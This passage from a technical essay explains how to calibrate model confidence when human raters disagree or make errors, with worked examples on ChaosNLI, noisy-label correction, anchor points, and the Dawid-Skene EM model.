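Asking the same rater twice gives some of the missing information, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues. If every rater independently picks the majority answer with probability 0.7 each time, a rater's two answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the raters hold stable views, the two answers always match. Repetition can therefore expose slips and guesses, but it can't distinguish a stable misconception from a stable taste, since the rater who lacks medical knowledge rejects the vitamin D claim every time.

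### The distribution of opinion as the target

One response to disagreement is to have the model predict how raters' opinions divide instead of a single correct label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the second is definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. The dataset ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each pair. In one pair, the first sentence says that an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and the second says that she is sewing. 35 people chose "correct", 34 "incorrect" and 31 "neither". It would be arbitrary to treat "correct" as the truth because it got one more vote than "incorrect".

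The usual way of measuring calibration can penalize a model for matching human opinion. Take 100 questions with two possible labels, and suppose that 70% of people choose the same label on each. A model that reproduces human opinion exactly gives that label a probability of 0.70. If researchers count the majority label as correct, the model's top choice is right on all 100 questions, so its accuracy is 1.00 and its ECE is 0.30. Adding 100 questions on which people are unanimous would lower the ECE to 0.15. To reach zero, the model would have to give the majority label a probability of 1.00 on every question, which would hide the disagreement.

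Baan and colleagues found the same effect on about 1,500 ChaosNLI pairs. A perfect copy of the votes had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that matched the majority only 74% of the time, had a lower ECE, 0.14. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03 but did little to bring its probabilities closer to the votes. Baan and colleagues measured this closeness with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, a model that reports 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 when the votes are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 is at a distance of 0.20. RoBERTa's average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

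A model that exactly reproduces the distribution of raters' votes is calibrated to individual judgments, because when it gives an answer 70%, a randomly chosen rater will choose that answer 70% of the time. It is miscalibrated only to the majority's verdict, which is a different variable. Baan and colleagues propose replacing ECE with the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote distribution. This works well with 100 votes per item but is risky with few. With a single vote on a yes-or-no question, the distance equals the absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule and rewards overstated confidence.

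Tao and colleagues, whose simulation the previous section described, base a correction method on the same idea. They fit temperature scaling separately to majority labels and to the full distribution of annotators' labels, then test both versions against labels drawn from individual annotators. The table gives the ECE for each version, using one of the two models they tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Labels per example | Unadjusted | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to the distribution |
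| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H (everyday photographs) | about 51 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 100 | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9, simulated | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5, simulated | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% |

A more flexible adjustment can shift probability between particular categories. For all four models in the table, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling when fitted to the majority labels, and better when fitted to the distribution. The choice of target therefore mattered more than the flexibility of the method. But temperature scaling adjusts every prediction by the same constant, so the improvement in the table comes from lowering confidence on every example and doesn't show that the model learned which examples people disagree on.

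The skin datasets also show a drawback of this target. Tao and colleagues had no set of doctors' readings for each photograph, so they simulated doctors who start from the recorded diagnosis and err at fixed rates. All disagreement between these doctors is therefore error. In the ISIC simulation, a doctor who sees a melanoma names it 73% of the time. A model that recognized a melanoma with certainty would still have to report 0.73 to count as calibrated, and would count as badly overconfident if it reported 0.99. In at least 93% of melanoma cases, a majority of nine such doctors would name the melanoma, so the majority label is much closer to the truth than the distribution that replaces it.

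Using the distribution of opinion is easier to defend when the question is how people react to something. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) uses it for ratings of the severity of cyberbullying, and finds that a 12-parameter adjustment after training recovers most of that distribution. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide when a hate speech classifier should answer. A second model estimates how a crowd would divide, and the classifier abstains if its probabilities are too far from that estimate. The paper also applies the method to natural language inference, where it's less obvious that raters are reporting reactions rather than making mistakes.

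### Why a share of raters is not a probability

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object that the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they suppose that 80% of people say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model calibrated to this population would give a flat Earth a probability of 10%, even though it has access to the scientific evidence. If it also sampled its answers from this distribution, it would confidently answer that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. They argue that Baan and colleagues confuse belief with truth in this way in the 2022 paper, by treating a model that matches the annotators' proportions as calibrated by definition.

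The share can also be too low. Suppose that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone judges it, and that ten raters make independent judgments, each with a 70% chance of being correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.7/0.3, and each rejection divides them by the same amount. If seven raters accept and three reject, four of the acceptances remain after cancellation, so the odds are

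(0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

which is a probability of 97%. If 14 of 20 raters accept, the share is still 70%, but the probability is 99.9%. Wagner and Abend make the general point that if mistakes behave like random noise, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows, while the expected share stays where it is.

Like majority voting, this calculation fails if most raters share a misconception (see "What if raters share the same mistakes?"). So a 70% share is compatible with near certainty that the majority is right or that it is wrong. Converting the share into a probability requires knowing how the raters reached their verdicts.

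The 2022 paper by Baan and colleagues limits its claim to tasks where disagreement is inherent and no real correct label exists, so the flat Earth is not quite a fair counterexample. They also describe telling such disagreement from noise as an important challenge. The objection is stronger against datasets that mix genuine ambiguity with mistakes, because the distribution of votes includes both.

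Baan, Fernández and colleagues drew a distinction in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) that answers part of the criticism Wagner and Abend made two years later. A model can be uncertain about whether its prediction is wrong, or about which labels people would choose, and researchers often use the same probabilities for both. If a model gives two labels 50% each, it may mean that people are evenly divided or that the model has no basis for choosing between them, and a reader would want to act differently in each case. Baan and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities for human opinion and estimating the risk of error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict mistakes. On the loom question, the probabilities would be roughly a third for each label, and the separate estimate could still indicate high confidence in them.

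Models' confidence scores do not necessarily reflect how much raters disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the spread of five human politeness ratings on each of 498 requests. No model's confidence tracked the spread. This would be a defect if the confidence were meant to predict how opinions vary, but there is no reason to expect it to track the spread if it is only the model's estimated chance of matching a reference label.

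Wagner and Abend reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They want models to state probabilities explicitly in their answers. A model that does this can report that a minority believes the Earth is flat without giving that belief any credence. The two positions are then compatible, as long as someone decides which questions have a right answer and which have only a distribution of opinion.

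### What would show a rater to be mistaken?

To decide whether disagreement is a sign of error, a developer can ask what would show that a rater was mistaken. If there is something that would, such as a second look, a measurement or a reliable source, the question has a right answer and the model's confidence should track it. If a rater could read the item carefully, understand the question, know all the relevant facts and still disagree, confidence can only be calibrated to the distribution of opinion.

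In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned part of this test into a procedure. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

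In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives only a lower limit. One chose "correct". Another chose "incorrect" because the text says 5 or 6 cents. These last two annotators rejected their own explanations on rereading, so the disagreement came from two mistakes, and "neither" was the one defensible answer.

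Annotators withdrew every explanation for at least one label on 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). Baan and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both treat disagreement in ChaosNLI as mostly genuine, but this result suggests that much of it may not be. The evidence is indirect, because the four annotators gave new labels rather than reviewing the original 100 votes. After annotators removed their own errors, the average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which means many pairs still had more than one label that an annotator defended.

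*ToxiREX* (2026), a paper on a dataset of toxic comments, found a similar mixture. Annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked which differing answers were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining disagreements, the annotators interpreted a comment differently but recognized that the other interpretation was valid.

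A rater's change of mind is good evidence of a slip, though the other explanations on the page might also talk someone out of a sound answer. It is poor evidence about missing knowledge, because people who hold a misconception usually stand by it. The vitamin D claim has to be checked against medical research, not just the raters' judgments. Most of the answers that developers want confidence scores for, such as a date, a diagnosis or the result of a calculation, also need a check beyond the raters' judgments. Disagreement among raters doesn't make these answers matters of opinion, and raters can be wrong about them even when they all agree.

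When a question is ambiguous, a developer should first ask whether the raters would agree if the instructions were clearer. If they would, the remedy is to rewrite the question and collect new labels. If the user's meaning is unknown, the model can give a separate confidence for each reading. The share of raters who chose a reading is at most a rough guide to what this user meant.

Raters can misreport their own opinions, even on matters of taste. Chew and colleagues allow for this in a version of their model where each rater has an individual true label but sometimes fails to report it. Suppose that 75% of people find a tweet offensive, but each rater clicks at random one time in five. The share of "offensive" labels will be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. A model that predicts this share exactly will understate how many people take offense by five percentage points, so calibration to opinion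 also requires an estimate of how often raters err.

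## What can be learned from one judgment per answer?

Suppose that raters judge a large number of answers, each answer once, and accept 60% of them. If the raters never make mistakes, 60% of the answers are correct. If they accept 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, like the usual rater in the earlier sections, then 0.6 = 0.2 + 0.7 × accuracy, so about 57% are correct. If they never accept a wrong answer but reject a quarter of the right ones, 80% are correct. All three explanations fit the verdicts perfectly. Collecting ten times as many verdicts would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not help anyone choose between the explanations.

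A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind observed, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Here the acceptance rate is identified, but the accuracy is not.

### Different accounts of the same verdicts

Information about the individual answers narrows the possibilities without settling the matter. Take the 1,000 answers from the first section, in groups of 200, 300 and 500, of which 50%, 60% and 84% are correct. The usual rater accepts 55%, 62% and 78.8% of them. A developer who sees only these acceptance rates could explain them in many ways:

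| Assumed a and b | Correct, group 1 | Correct, group 2 | Correct, group 3 | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 (perfect raters) | 55% | 62% | 79% | 69% |
| 0.2 and 0.9 (the true rates) | 50% | 60% | 84% | 70% |
| 0 and 0.8 | 69% | 78% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 17% | 40% | 96% | 63% |

Some accounts are impossible because the chance of acceptance always lies between a and b. So a can't be above 0.55, the lowest acceptance rate in the data, and b can't be below 0.788, the highest. Every pair within those limits fits the data, so the overall accuracy is only *partially identified*, meaning confined to a range, in this case 31% to 88%. This range assumes that raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones (b is larger than a). Without that assumption, raters who accept 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would produce the same acceptance rates as raters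 who accept 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, if every group's shares of right and wrong answers were swapped.

The same problem arises when raters choose among several labels. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example in which raters choose three labels 25%, 45% and 30% of the time. One set of error rates implies a probability of 0.59 that the second label is correct, and another implies 0.70.

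Estimating the error rates while training a neural network does not avoid the problem unless the developer makes a further assumption. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) explains that infinitely many combinations of networks and error rates reach the same lowest loss, including one in which the estimated error rates are zero and the network just predicts the verdicts.

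### Correcting the labels when a and b are known

The difficulty disappears if the developer knows a and b, for example because experts have checked a sample of the answers (see "What further evidence can tie confidence to the truth?"). Solving the acceptance formula q = a + (b − a)p for p gives

p = (q − a)/(b − a).

If a model trained on the usual rater's verdicts reports 0.83, the answer's chance of being correct is 0.63/0.7 = 0.90.

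A developer can also correct each label before training. Define the corrected label as

A* = (A − a)/(b − a).

With the usual rater, an accepted answer gets 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Neither number makes sense as a label for a single answer, but the average is right. A rater accepts a correct answer with probability b and an incorrect one with probability a, so

E[A* | Y = 1] = (b − a)/(b − a) = 1,
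E[A* | Y = 0] = (a − a)/(b − a) = 0.

The expected value of the corrected label therefore equals the true label. Of the 1,000 answers, the usual rater accepts 690 and rejects 310 on average, and (690 × 1.143 − 310 × 0.286)/1,000 = 0.70, the true accuracy. Squared error can be used directly with these labels. For answers with features x, the expected penalty for reporting c is (c − p)² plus the variance of A*, which doesn't depend on c, so the best report is now p instead of q. Testers can use the same correction when they measure calibration (see "How can calibration to truth be tested with fallible labels?").

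Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend the idea to other losses. Let L(c, 1) be the loss for reporting c when the answer is correct and L(c, 0) the loss when it is incorrect. Their corrected loss can be written as

A* · L(c, 1) + (1 − A*) · L(c, 0).

With the usual rater, this is (8/7)L(c, 1) − (1/7)L(c, 0) for an accepted answer and (9/7)L(c, 0) − (2/7)L(c, 1) for a rejected one. The rater accepts a correct answer nine times in ten, so for a correct answer the weight on L(c, 1) averages 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1, and the weight on L(c, 0) averages −0.9 × 1/7 + 0.1 × 9/7 = 0. The average is therefore L(c, 1), the loss on the true label.

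The proof covers bounded losses, so it doesn't apply to the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. For an accepted answer, the corrected logarithmic score falls without limit as the reported confidence c approaches 1, because the subtracted term goes to infinity. A network that can memorize individual verdicts could therefore keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain of them. Using squared error, which stays finite, would prevent this, as would capping the reported confidence below 1.

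The correction is accurate only if the developer's estimates of a and b are accurate. Suppose the developer believes b is 0.95 when it is 0.90. An answer with a 95% chance of being correct has an 86.5% chance of acceptance, which the formula turns into 0.665/0.75 = 0.89. If the developer instead believes b is 0.85, the result is 1.02, which is too high to be a probability, so the developer can at least tell that something is wrong. Mistakes about b matter most for answers that are probably right, and mistakes about a matter most for answers that are probably wrong.

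### The price of a small gap

Dividing by b − a also magnifies the random variation in the verdicts. The variance of a corrected label is q(1 − q)/(b − a)², so halving b − a roughly quadruples the variance. The table shows how many verdicts are needed to estimate accuracy as precisely as with one true label, for a set of answers of which 70% are correct.

| a | b | Gap | Corrected label if accepted | Corrected label if rejected | Verdicts per true label |
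| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.14 | −0.29 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | −5 | 117 |

Correcting for raters with a gap of 0.7 takes few extra verdicts. For raters who barely do better than chance, 10,000 verdicts are less informative than 100 true labels. The guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove for training has the same form. Its main error term is proportional to 1/(b − a), so the number of labels needed to keep that term fixed typically grows as 1/(b − a)². Their corrections worked well in their own tests, classifying more than 88% of examples correctly on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

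### Reading the rates from the extremes

Several methods try to find a and b from the verdicts alone. Most rely on *anchor points*, which are answers whose features make them certain to be correct or certain to be incorrect. If p = 1, the acceptance formula gives q = b, and if p = 0, it gives q = a. Nobody has to know in advance which answers are anchor points, because every acceptance probability lies between a and b. If both kinds of anchor point exist, the lowest acceptance probability among all the answers is a and the highest is b.

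If they don't exist, the method can go badly wrong. Suppose that the chances of being correct run only from p_min to p_max. The developer takes the lowest acceptance probability for a and the highest for b, and so estimates the chance that an answer is correct as

(q − q_min)/(q_max − q_min) = (p − p_min)/(p_max − p_min).

The right-hand side no longer depends on the raters' error rates, so the estimate would be just as wrong if the raters were perfect. The mistake is assuming that the model can be certain about some answers. In the three groups above, the lowest and highest acceptance rates are 0.55 and 0.788, so the developer would conclude that 0%, 29% and 100% of the answers are correct, when the true figures are 50%, 60% and 84%.

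Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, replace anchor points with a weaker condition they call *mutual irreducibility*. It holds if the feature distribution of correct answers is not a mixture that contains the distribution of incorrect answers, and vice versa. They show that this is equivalent to p coming arbitrarily close to 0 for some answers and to 1 for others. Suppose each answer's only feature is a single score. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width around different centers, the condition holds, although no score makes it certain that an answer is right or wrong. If the curve for right answers is wider, right answers predominate at both very low and very high scores, so p cannot come arbitrarily close to 0 and the condition fails.

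No set of verdicts could show that mutual irreducibility is false. Blanchard and colleagues prove that whenever accepted and rejected items differ at all in their features, exactly one account of the verdicts satisfies the condition. That account assumes the most label error, measured as the share of accepted items that are wrong plus the share of rejected items that are right. They also show that it is the only solution with certain attractive properties, such as treating both classes alike and not jumping when the error rates change slightly. These properties are good reasons to prefer it as a convention, but they are not evidence that a particular model has near-certain answers of both kinds.

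Two papers from 2021 relax other parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues still need anchor points to exist, but don't try to find them. They fit the error rates and the network together, and among the solutions that fit equally well, they favor the one whose predictions are furthest apart. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for anchor points, but only when there are three or more categories. With three categories, each item's true probabilities are a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. If the points are spread widely enough along the sides, only one smallest triangle fits around them, even if no point lies in a corner. With two categories, the triangle becomes a line, and only points at both ends can determine its length, so the paper's condition still requires anchor points for labels that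 record only "correct" or "incorrect".

Their experiments show how much can depend on such items. They took CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, removed the 10% of images in each category that looked most certain, and then gave 45% of the remaining images the label of one particular wrong category. Without the removed images, the accuracy of a standard method that estimates error rates from extreme predictions fell from 77% to 54%, with large differences between runs. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' method fell only from 89% to 84%.

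### Certain answers to hard questions

Even if anchor points exist, a developer has to estimate acceptance probabilities accurately at the extremes, where errors matter most. Blanchard and colleagues tested this on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, with 10% of the images under one label and 25% of those under the other mislabeled. Estimating these rates from the extreme probabilities gave 11% and 6%. A second method, which searches for the images among which one label is rarest relative to the other and allows for sampling error, gave 13% and 26%. In four tests with known rates, it was always within about 3 percentage points. Other researchers have had better results with the extremes, using different ways to estimate the probabilities.

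Overconfidence is one cause of the problem. The usual rater accepts each kind of answer at most 90% of the time, but a neural network trained on that rater's verdicts may give some answers 0.98, and the developer would then take b to be 0.98. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on faulty labels tend to give predictions outside the possible range, far more than networks trained on clean labels do.

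A more basic problem with hard questions is that a model may never be justified in being certain that its answer is right. The reviewers who audited Humanity's Last Exam left more than a quarter of its items uncertain. Answers that are certainly wrong are easier to find, such as a date in the wrong century or a negative length.

However, raters will notice those mistakes too. The method assumes that raters' error rates are the same on anchor points as on every other answer, and this is least plausible for the answers that make the best anchor points. Suppose raters accept 2% of absurd answers and 99% of obviously correct ones, but on hard questions they accept 20% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. A developer who applies the rates from the easy cases to a hard question would convert an acceptance probability of 0.55 into 0.546, when the true chance that the answer is correct is 0.50.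 The correction would have almost no effect on hard questions, where it is needed.

Nor does a high acceptance probability prove that an answer is an anchor point, since it may only mean that the answer is fluent.

### Error rates that differ from answer to answer

All the methods so far assume class-conditional errors. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, point out that people mislabel a blurred photograph more often than a sharp one, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. They also cite a statistical test from 2021 that detected violations of it in real datasets.

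If the errors are answer-dependent, each kind of answer has its own acceptance rates, a(x) and b(x), and the formula becomes

q(x) = a(x) + (b(x) − a(x)) · p(x).

The verdicts determine q(x) on the left-hand side, but p(x), a(x) and b(x) on the right are all unknown. If q(x) is 0.6, the answer could be certainly correct, with raters who accept it 60% of the time when it is right, or certainly incorrect, with raters who mistakenly accept it 60% of the time. Without some restriction on a(x) and b(x), any value of p(x) between 0 and 1 fits.

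Anchor points elsewhere in the data don't help. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers concern an obscure subject, and raters accept 60% of them. These answers could all be right or all be wrong, with the other nine tenths unchanged, and the verdicts would be the same. Any rule for accepting or rejecting the obscure answers therefore does badly in at least one of the two cases. Im and Grigas prove more generally that, in the worst case, every method that learns only from the verdicts has an error proportional to the average rate of label errors, and more data can't remove it. This holds even if anchor points exist and few answers are close to an even chance. They also prove a weak upper limit on the harm from training on the verdicts as they are. The extra error is at most three times the largest sum of the two error rates, or 3 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.9 for the usual rater.

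Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, locate the damage more exactly, for someone who only wants to decide whether each answer is more likely right than wrong. They compare how far the chance of acceptance and the chance of being correct lie from one half:

signal = (q − ½)/(p − ½), or 0 if the ratio is negative.

For an answer with p = 0.9 and q = 0.83, the signal is 0.33/0.4, or about 0.83. The signal is zero if the raters lean toward accepting an answer that is probably wrong or rejecting one that is probably right. Suppose the signal is strong for all but a share ε of the answers. Then in the worst case, any method that learns only from the verdicts has an error rate at least ε/2 above that of the best possible rule, however much data it has. Training on the verdicts as if they were the truth gives an error rate at most ε above that of the best rule, plus an amount that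 shrinks as the data grow. For these decisions, ignoring the rater errors is therefore close to the best anyone can do without further assumptions. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier this way and got the best results so far on a benchmark of photographs with real human label errors.

Their result doesn't carry over to confidence, because a model trained this way may make nearly the best decisions and still output a confidence of q for every answer. The result also concerns the worst case over all patterns of error, so a developer who knows more about the errors can do better. With the usual rater, for example, the corrected cut-off of 0.55 avoids all the mistakes that a cut-off of 0.50 would cause.

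### What weaker assumptions can restore

Assumptions about how the errors vary can recover part of what is lost. The earlier conditions from Menon and colleagues preserve either the order of the answers or the decision at a threshold of one half. The table compares these conditions with the stronger assumptions, with b > a throughout.

| Assumption about rater errors | Ranking | Decision at one half | Probability |
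| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same a and b for all answers, both known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same a and b, unknown, with anchor points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same a and b, unknown, without anchor points | Yes | Not in general | Only a range |
| Right and wrong versions misjudged equally often, at a rate that varies but stays below one half | No | Yes | No |
| Errors most common on borderline answers, and wrongful rejection not growing relative to wrongful acceptance as p rises | Yes | Only if both error rates are equal | No |
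| None | No | No | No |

An experiment by Menon and colleagues shows that a model can make accurate decisions from inaccurate probabilities. They generated points on a plane and assigned each to one of two classes according to which side of a line it fell on, so the true probability was always 0 or 1. Then they flipped labels at random, half of them at the line and fewer farther away. At a score of 1 on their scale, the flip rate is 27%, so a point that certainly belongs to the first class has only a 73% chance of being labeled that way. A model trained on 5,000 of these labels gave probabilities that closely matched these frequencies. With a threshold of one half, it put 99.46% of new points in the right class, but its probabilities near the line were badly underconfident. The training labels could not reveal this error, because error-free labels for points that really had a 73% chance of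 belonging to the first class would have looked exactly the same.

Limits on the error rates are more useful for confidence than assumptions about their pattern. Suppose a developer can defend the claim that raters accept every kind of wrong answer at most 30% of the time and every kind of right answer at least 80% of the time. If q is the probability that a rater accepts an answer, the chance that the answer is correct lies between (q − 0.3)/0.7 and q/0.8, or 1 if that is smaller. When q is 0.70, the chance is between 0.57 and 0.88. The hospital that wants at least a 95% chance could act on an answer only if q were 0.965 or more. Even an answer that was certain to be correct would not qualify if one rater in five rejected it, because q would be only 0.8.

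## When do several judgments per answer reveal the truth?

If only one rater judges an answer, a rejection may mean that the answer is bad or that the rater is strict. A second verdict on the same answer adds information that more answers judged once can't provide. Suppose that two raters each accept 62% of a model's answers. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept about 38% of the answers (0.62²). If they both accept 50%, something about the answers must be influencing both raters in the same direction. Under certain assumptions, that something is whether the answer is correct, and the pattern of agreement shows how strongly each rater responds to it.

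### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard model comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when the true values are unknown. In its example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

When raters can only accept or reject an answer, the model has three parts. Each answer is correct with probability μ, the share of correct answers. Each rater j accepts an incorrect answer with probability a_j and a correct one with probability b_j, so raters may differ in skill and strictness. The raters' errors are conditionally independent, as in the earlier calculation for majority votes. Statisticians call this a *latent-class model* because every answer belongs to one of two unobserved classes.

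The model gives a probability for every pattern of verdicts. For example, the chance that the first two raters accept an answer and the third rejects it is

μ · b₁b₂(1 − b₃) + (1 − μ) · a₁a₂(1 − a₃).

Suppose three raters, all with the usual error rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, each judge the same 10,000 answers, of which 60% are correct. On average, their verdicts are as follows.

| Raters who accept | Answers | Correct | Incorrect |
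| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4,406 | 4,374 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,842 | 1,458 | 384 |
| 1 | 1,698 | 162 | 1,536 |
| 0 | 2,054 | 6 | 2,048 |

A developer sees which raters accepted which answers, so they know the second column but not the last two. The model is useful if they can work out the last two from these verdicts.

### Counting knowns and unknowns

With R raters there are 2^R patterns of verdicts. Their frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply 2^R − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns are an a and a b for each rater, plus μ. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of the medical literature, set out the count:

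| Raters | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Two raters are not enough. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example in which two raters each accept half of the answers and agree on 62% of them. If half the answers are correct, the first rater could be right 90% of the time and the second 65%, the reverse could be true, or both could be right about 74.5% of the time. The data would look the same in all three cases, so we could not tell which rater is better however many more answers they judged.

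### Two raters and two groups of answers

Two raters are enough if the answers fall into two groups that differ in accuracy. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for two medical tests given to two populations. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, six in total. If the raters' error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of correct answers in each group.

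The calculation is short when both raters have the same a and b. Let q be the share of a group's answers that one rater accepts. The model then implies that

share both accept = (a + b)q − ab.

This is a straight line in q, and each group supplies one point on it. Suppose that 80% of the answers to easy questions are correct and 40% of the answers to hard ones. Each of the usual raters accepts 76% of the easy answers and 48% of the hard ones, and both raters accept 65.6% and 34.8%. The slope, a + b, is (0.656 − 0.348)/(0.76 − 0.48) = 1.1, so ab = 1.1 × 0.48 − 0.348 = 0.18. The two numbers that add up to 1.1 and multiply to 0.18 are 0.2 and 0.9. If the raters differ, the developer also needs the ratio of their gaps, which equals the ratio of the changes in their acceptance rates between the groups.

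Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also reported results for 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by laboratory culture. Among them, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The agreement is reassuring, especially because the method assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is not obvious for two skin tests. Hui and Walter thought the assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The check covers only missed cases, since all 362 patients had the disease.

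For a language model, the two groups could be answers with high and low confidence. Hanada and Futami split the data this way and point out that the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as the two groups differ in the share of correct answers. The more they differ, the more stable the estimates. The weak point is again the assumption that raters make mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions. Estimating the six unknowns uses all six frequencies, which leaves none to test this assumption.

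### Recovering the error rates from three raters

Three raters who judge the same answers need no groups. The developer computes three kinds of average from the verdicts. For the 10,000 answers above, they are:

- The acceptance rate of each rater, q = 0.62.
- The covariance of each pair, which is how much more often both accept than they would by coincidence. Any two raters both accept 50.2% of the answers, so the covariance is C = 0.502 − 0.62² = 0.1176.
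- The third central moment, the average of (A₁ − q)(A₂ − q)(A₃ − q). All three accept 44.06% of the answers, and multiplying out gives T = 0.4406 − 3 × 0.62 × 0.502 + 2 × 0.62³ = −0.016464.

Write g for the gap b − a. Under the model,

q = a + gμ,
C = μ(1 − μ)g²,
T = μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ)g³.

The gap enters T² and C³ with the same power, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

T²/C³ = (1 − 2μ)²/(μ(1 − μ)) = 1/(μ(1 − μ)) − 4.

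Here T²/C³ is 0.00027106/0.00162638 = 1/6. So μ(1 − μ) = 1/(4 + 1/6) = 0.24, and μ is either 0.6 or 0.4. The sign of T decides between them. If raters accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, g is positive, and a negative T requires 1 − 2μ to be negative. So μ = 0.6. The rest follows:

g² = 0.1176/0.24 = 0.49, so g = 0.7,
a = 0.62 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.2,
b = 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

We have now recovered the accuracy and both error rates from the verdicts alone. When the raters have different error rates, each pair has its own covariance, and we can find the first rater's gap from g₁² = C₁₂C₁₃/(C₂₃μ(1 − μ)).

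If we did not assume that g is positive, the mirror-image solution from the previous section, which swaps "correct" and "incorrect", would fit q, C and T just as well. Knowing that a single rater is better than chance is enough to rule it out.

These figures assume unlimited data. With 1,000 answers, the estimate of accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the true labels were known. Estimation is much harder with weak raters, because halving the gap divides the covariance by four and the third moment by eight, so μ has to be estimated from a number barely distinguishable from zero.

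### Expectation-maximisation

Solving the equations by hand becomes awkward with more raters, or when each rater has judged only some of the answers. Dawid and Skene instead looked for the values of μ, a_j and b_j that make the observed verdicts most probable. They used *expectation-maximisation* (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing the truth from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the guessed truth:

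1. Give every answer a starting probability of being correct, such as the share of raters who accepted it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. An answer with probability 0.67 counts as 0.67 of a correct answer and 0.33 of an incorrect one. Estimate μ as the average probability, b_j as the share of the "correct" total that rater j accepted, and a_j as the share of the "incorrect" total that rater j accepted.
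3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to compute a new probability for each answer from its verdicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

On the 10,000 answers, the first round gives μ = 0.620, a = 0.207 and b = 0.873. The second gives 0.615, 0.191 and 0.888, and the fifth 0.608, 0.193 and 0.896. The estimated accuracy takes about twenty rounds to reach 60.0%, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

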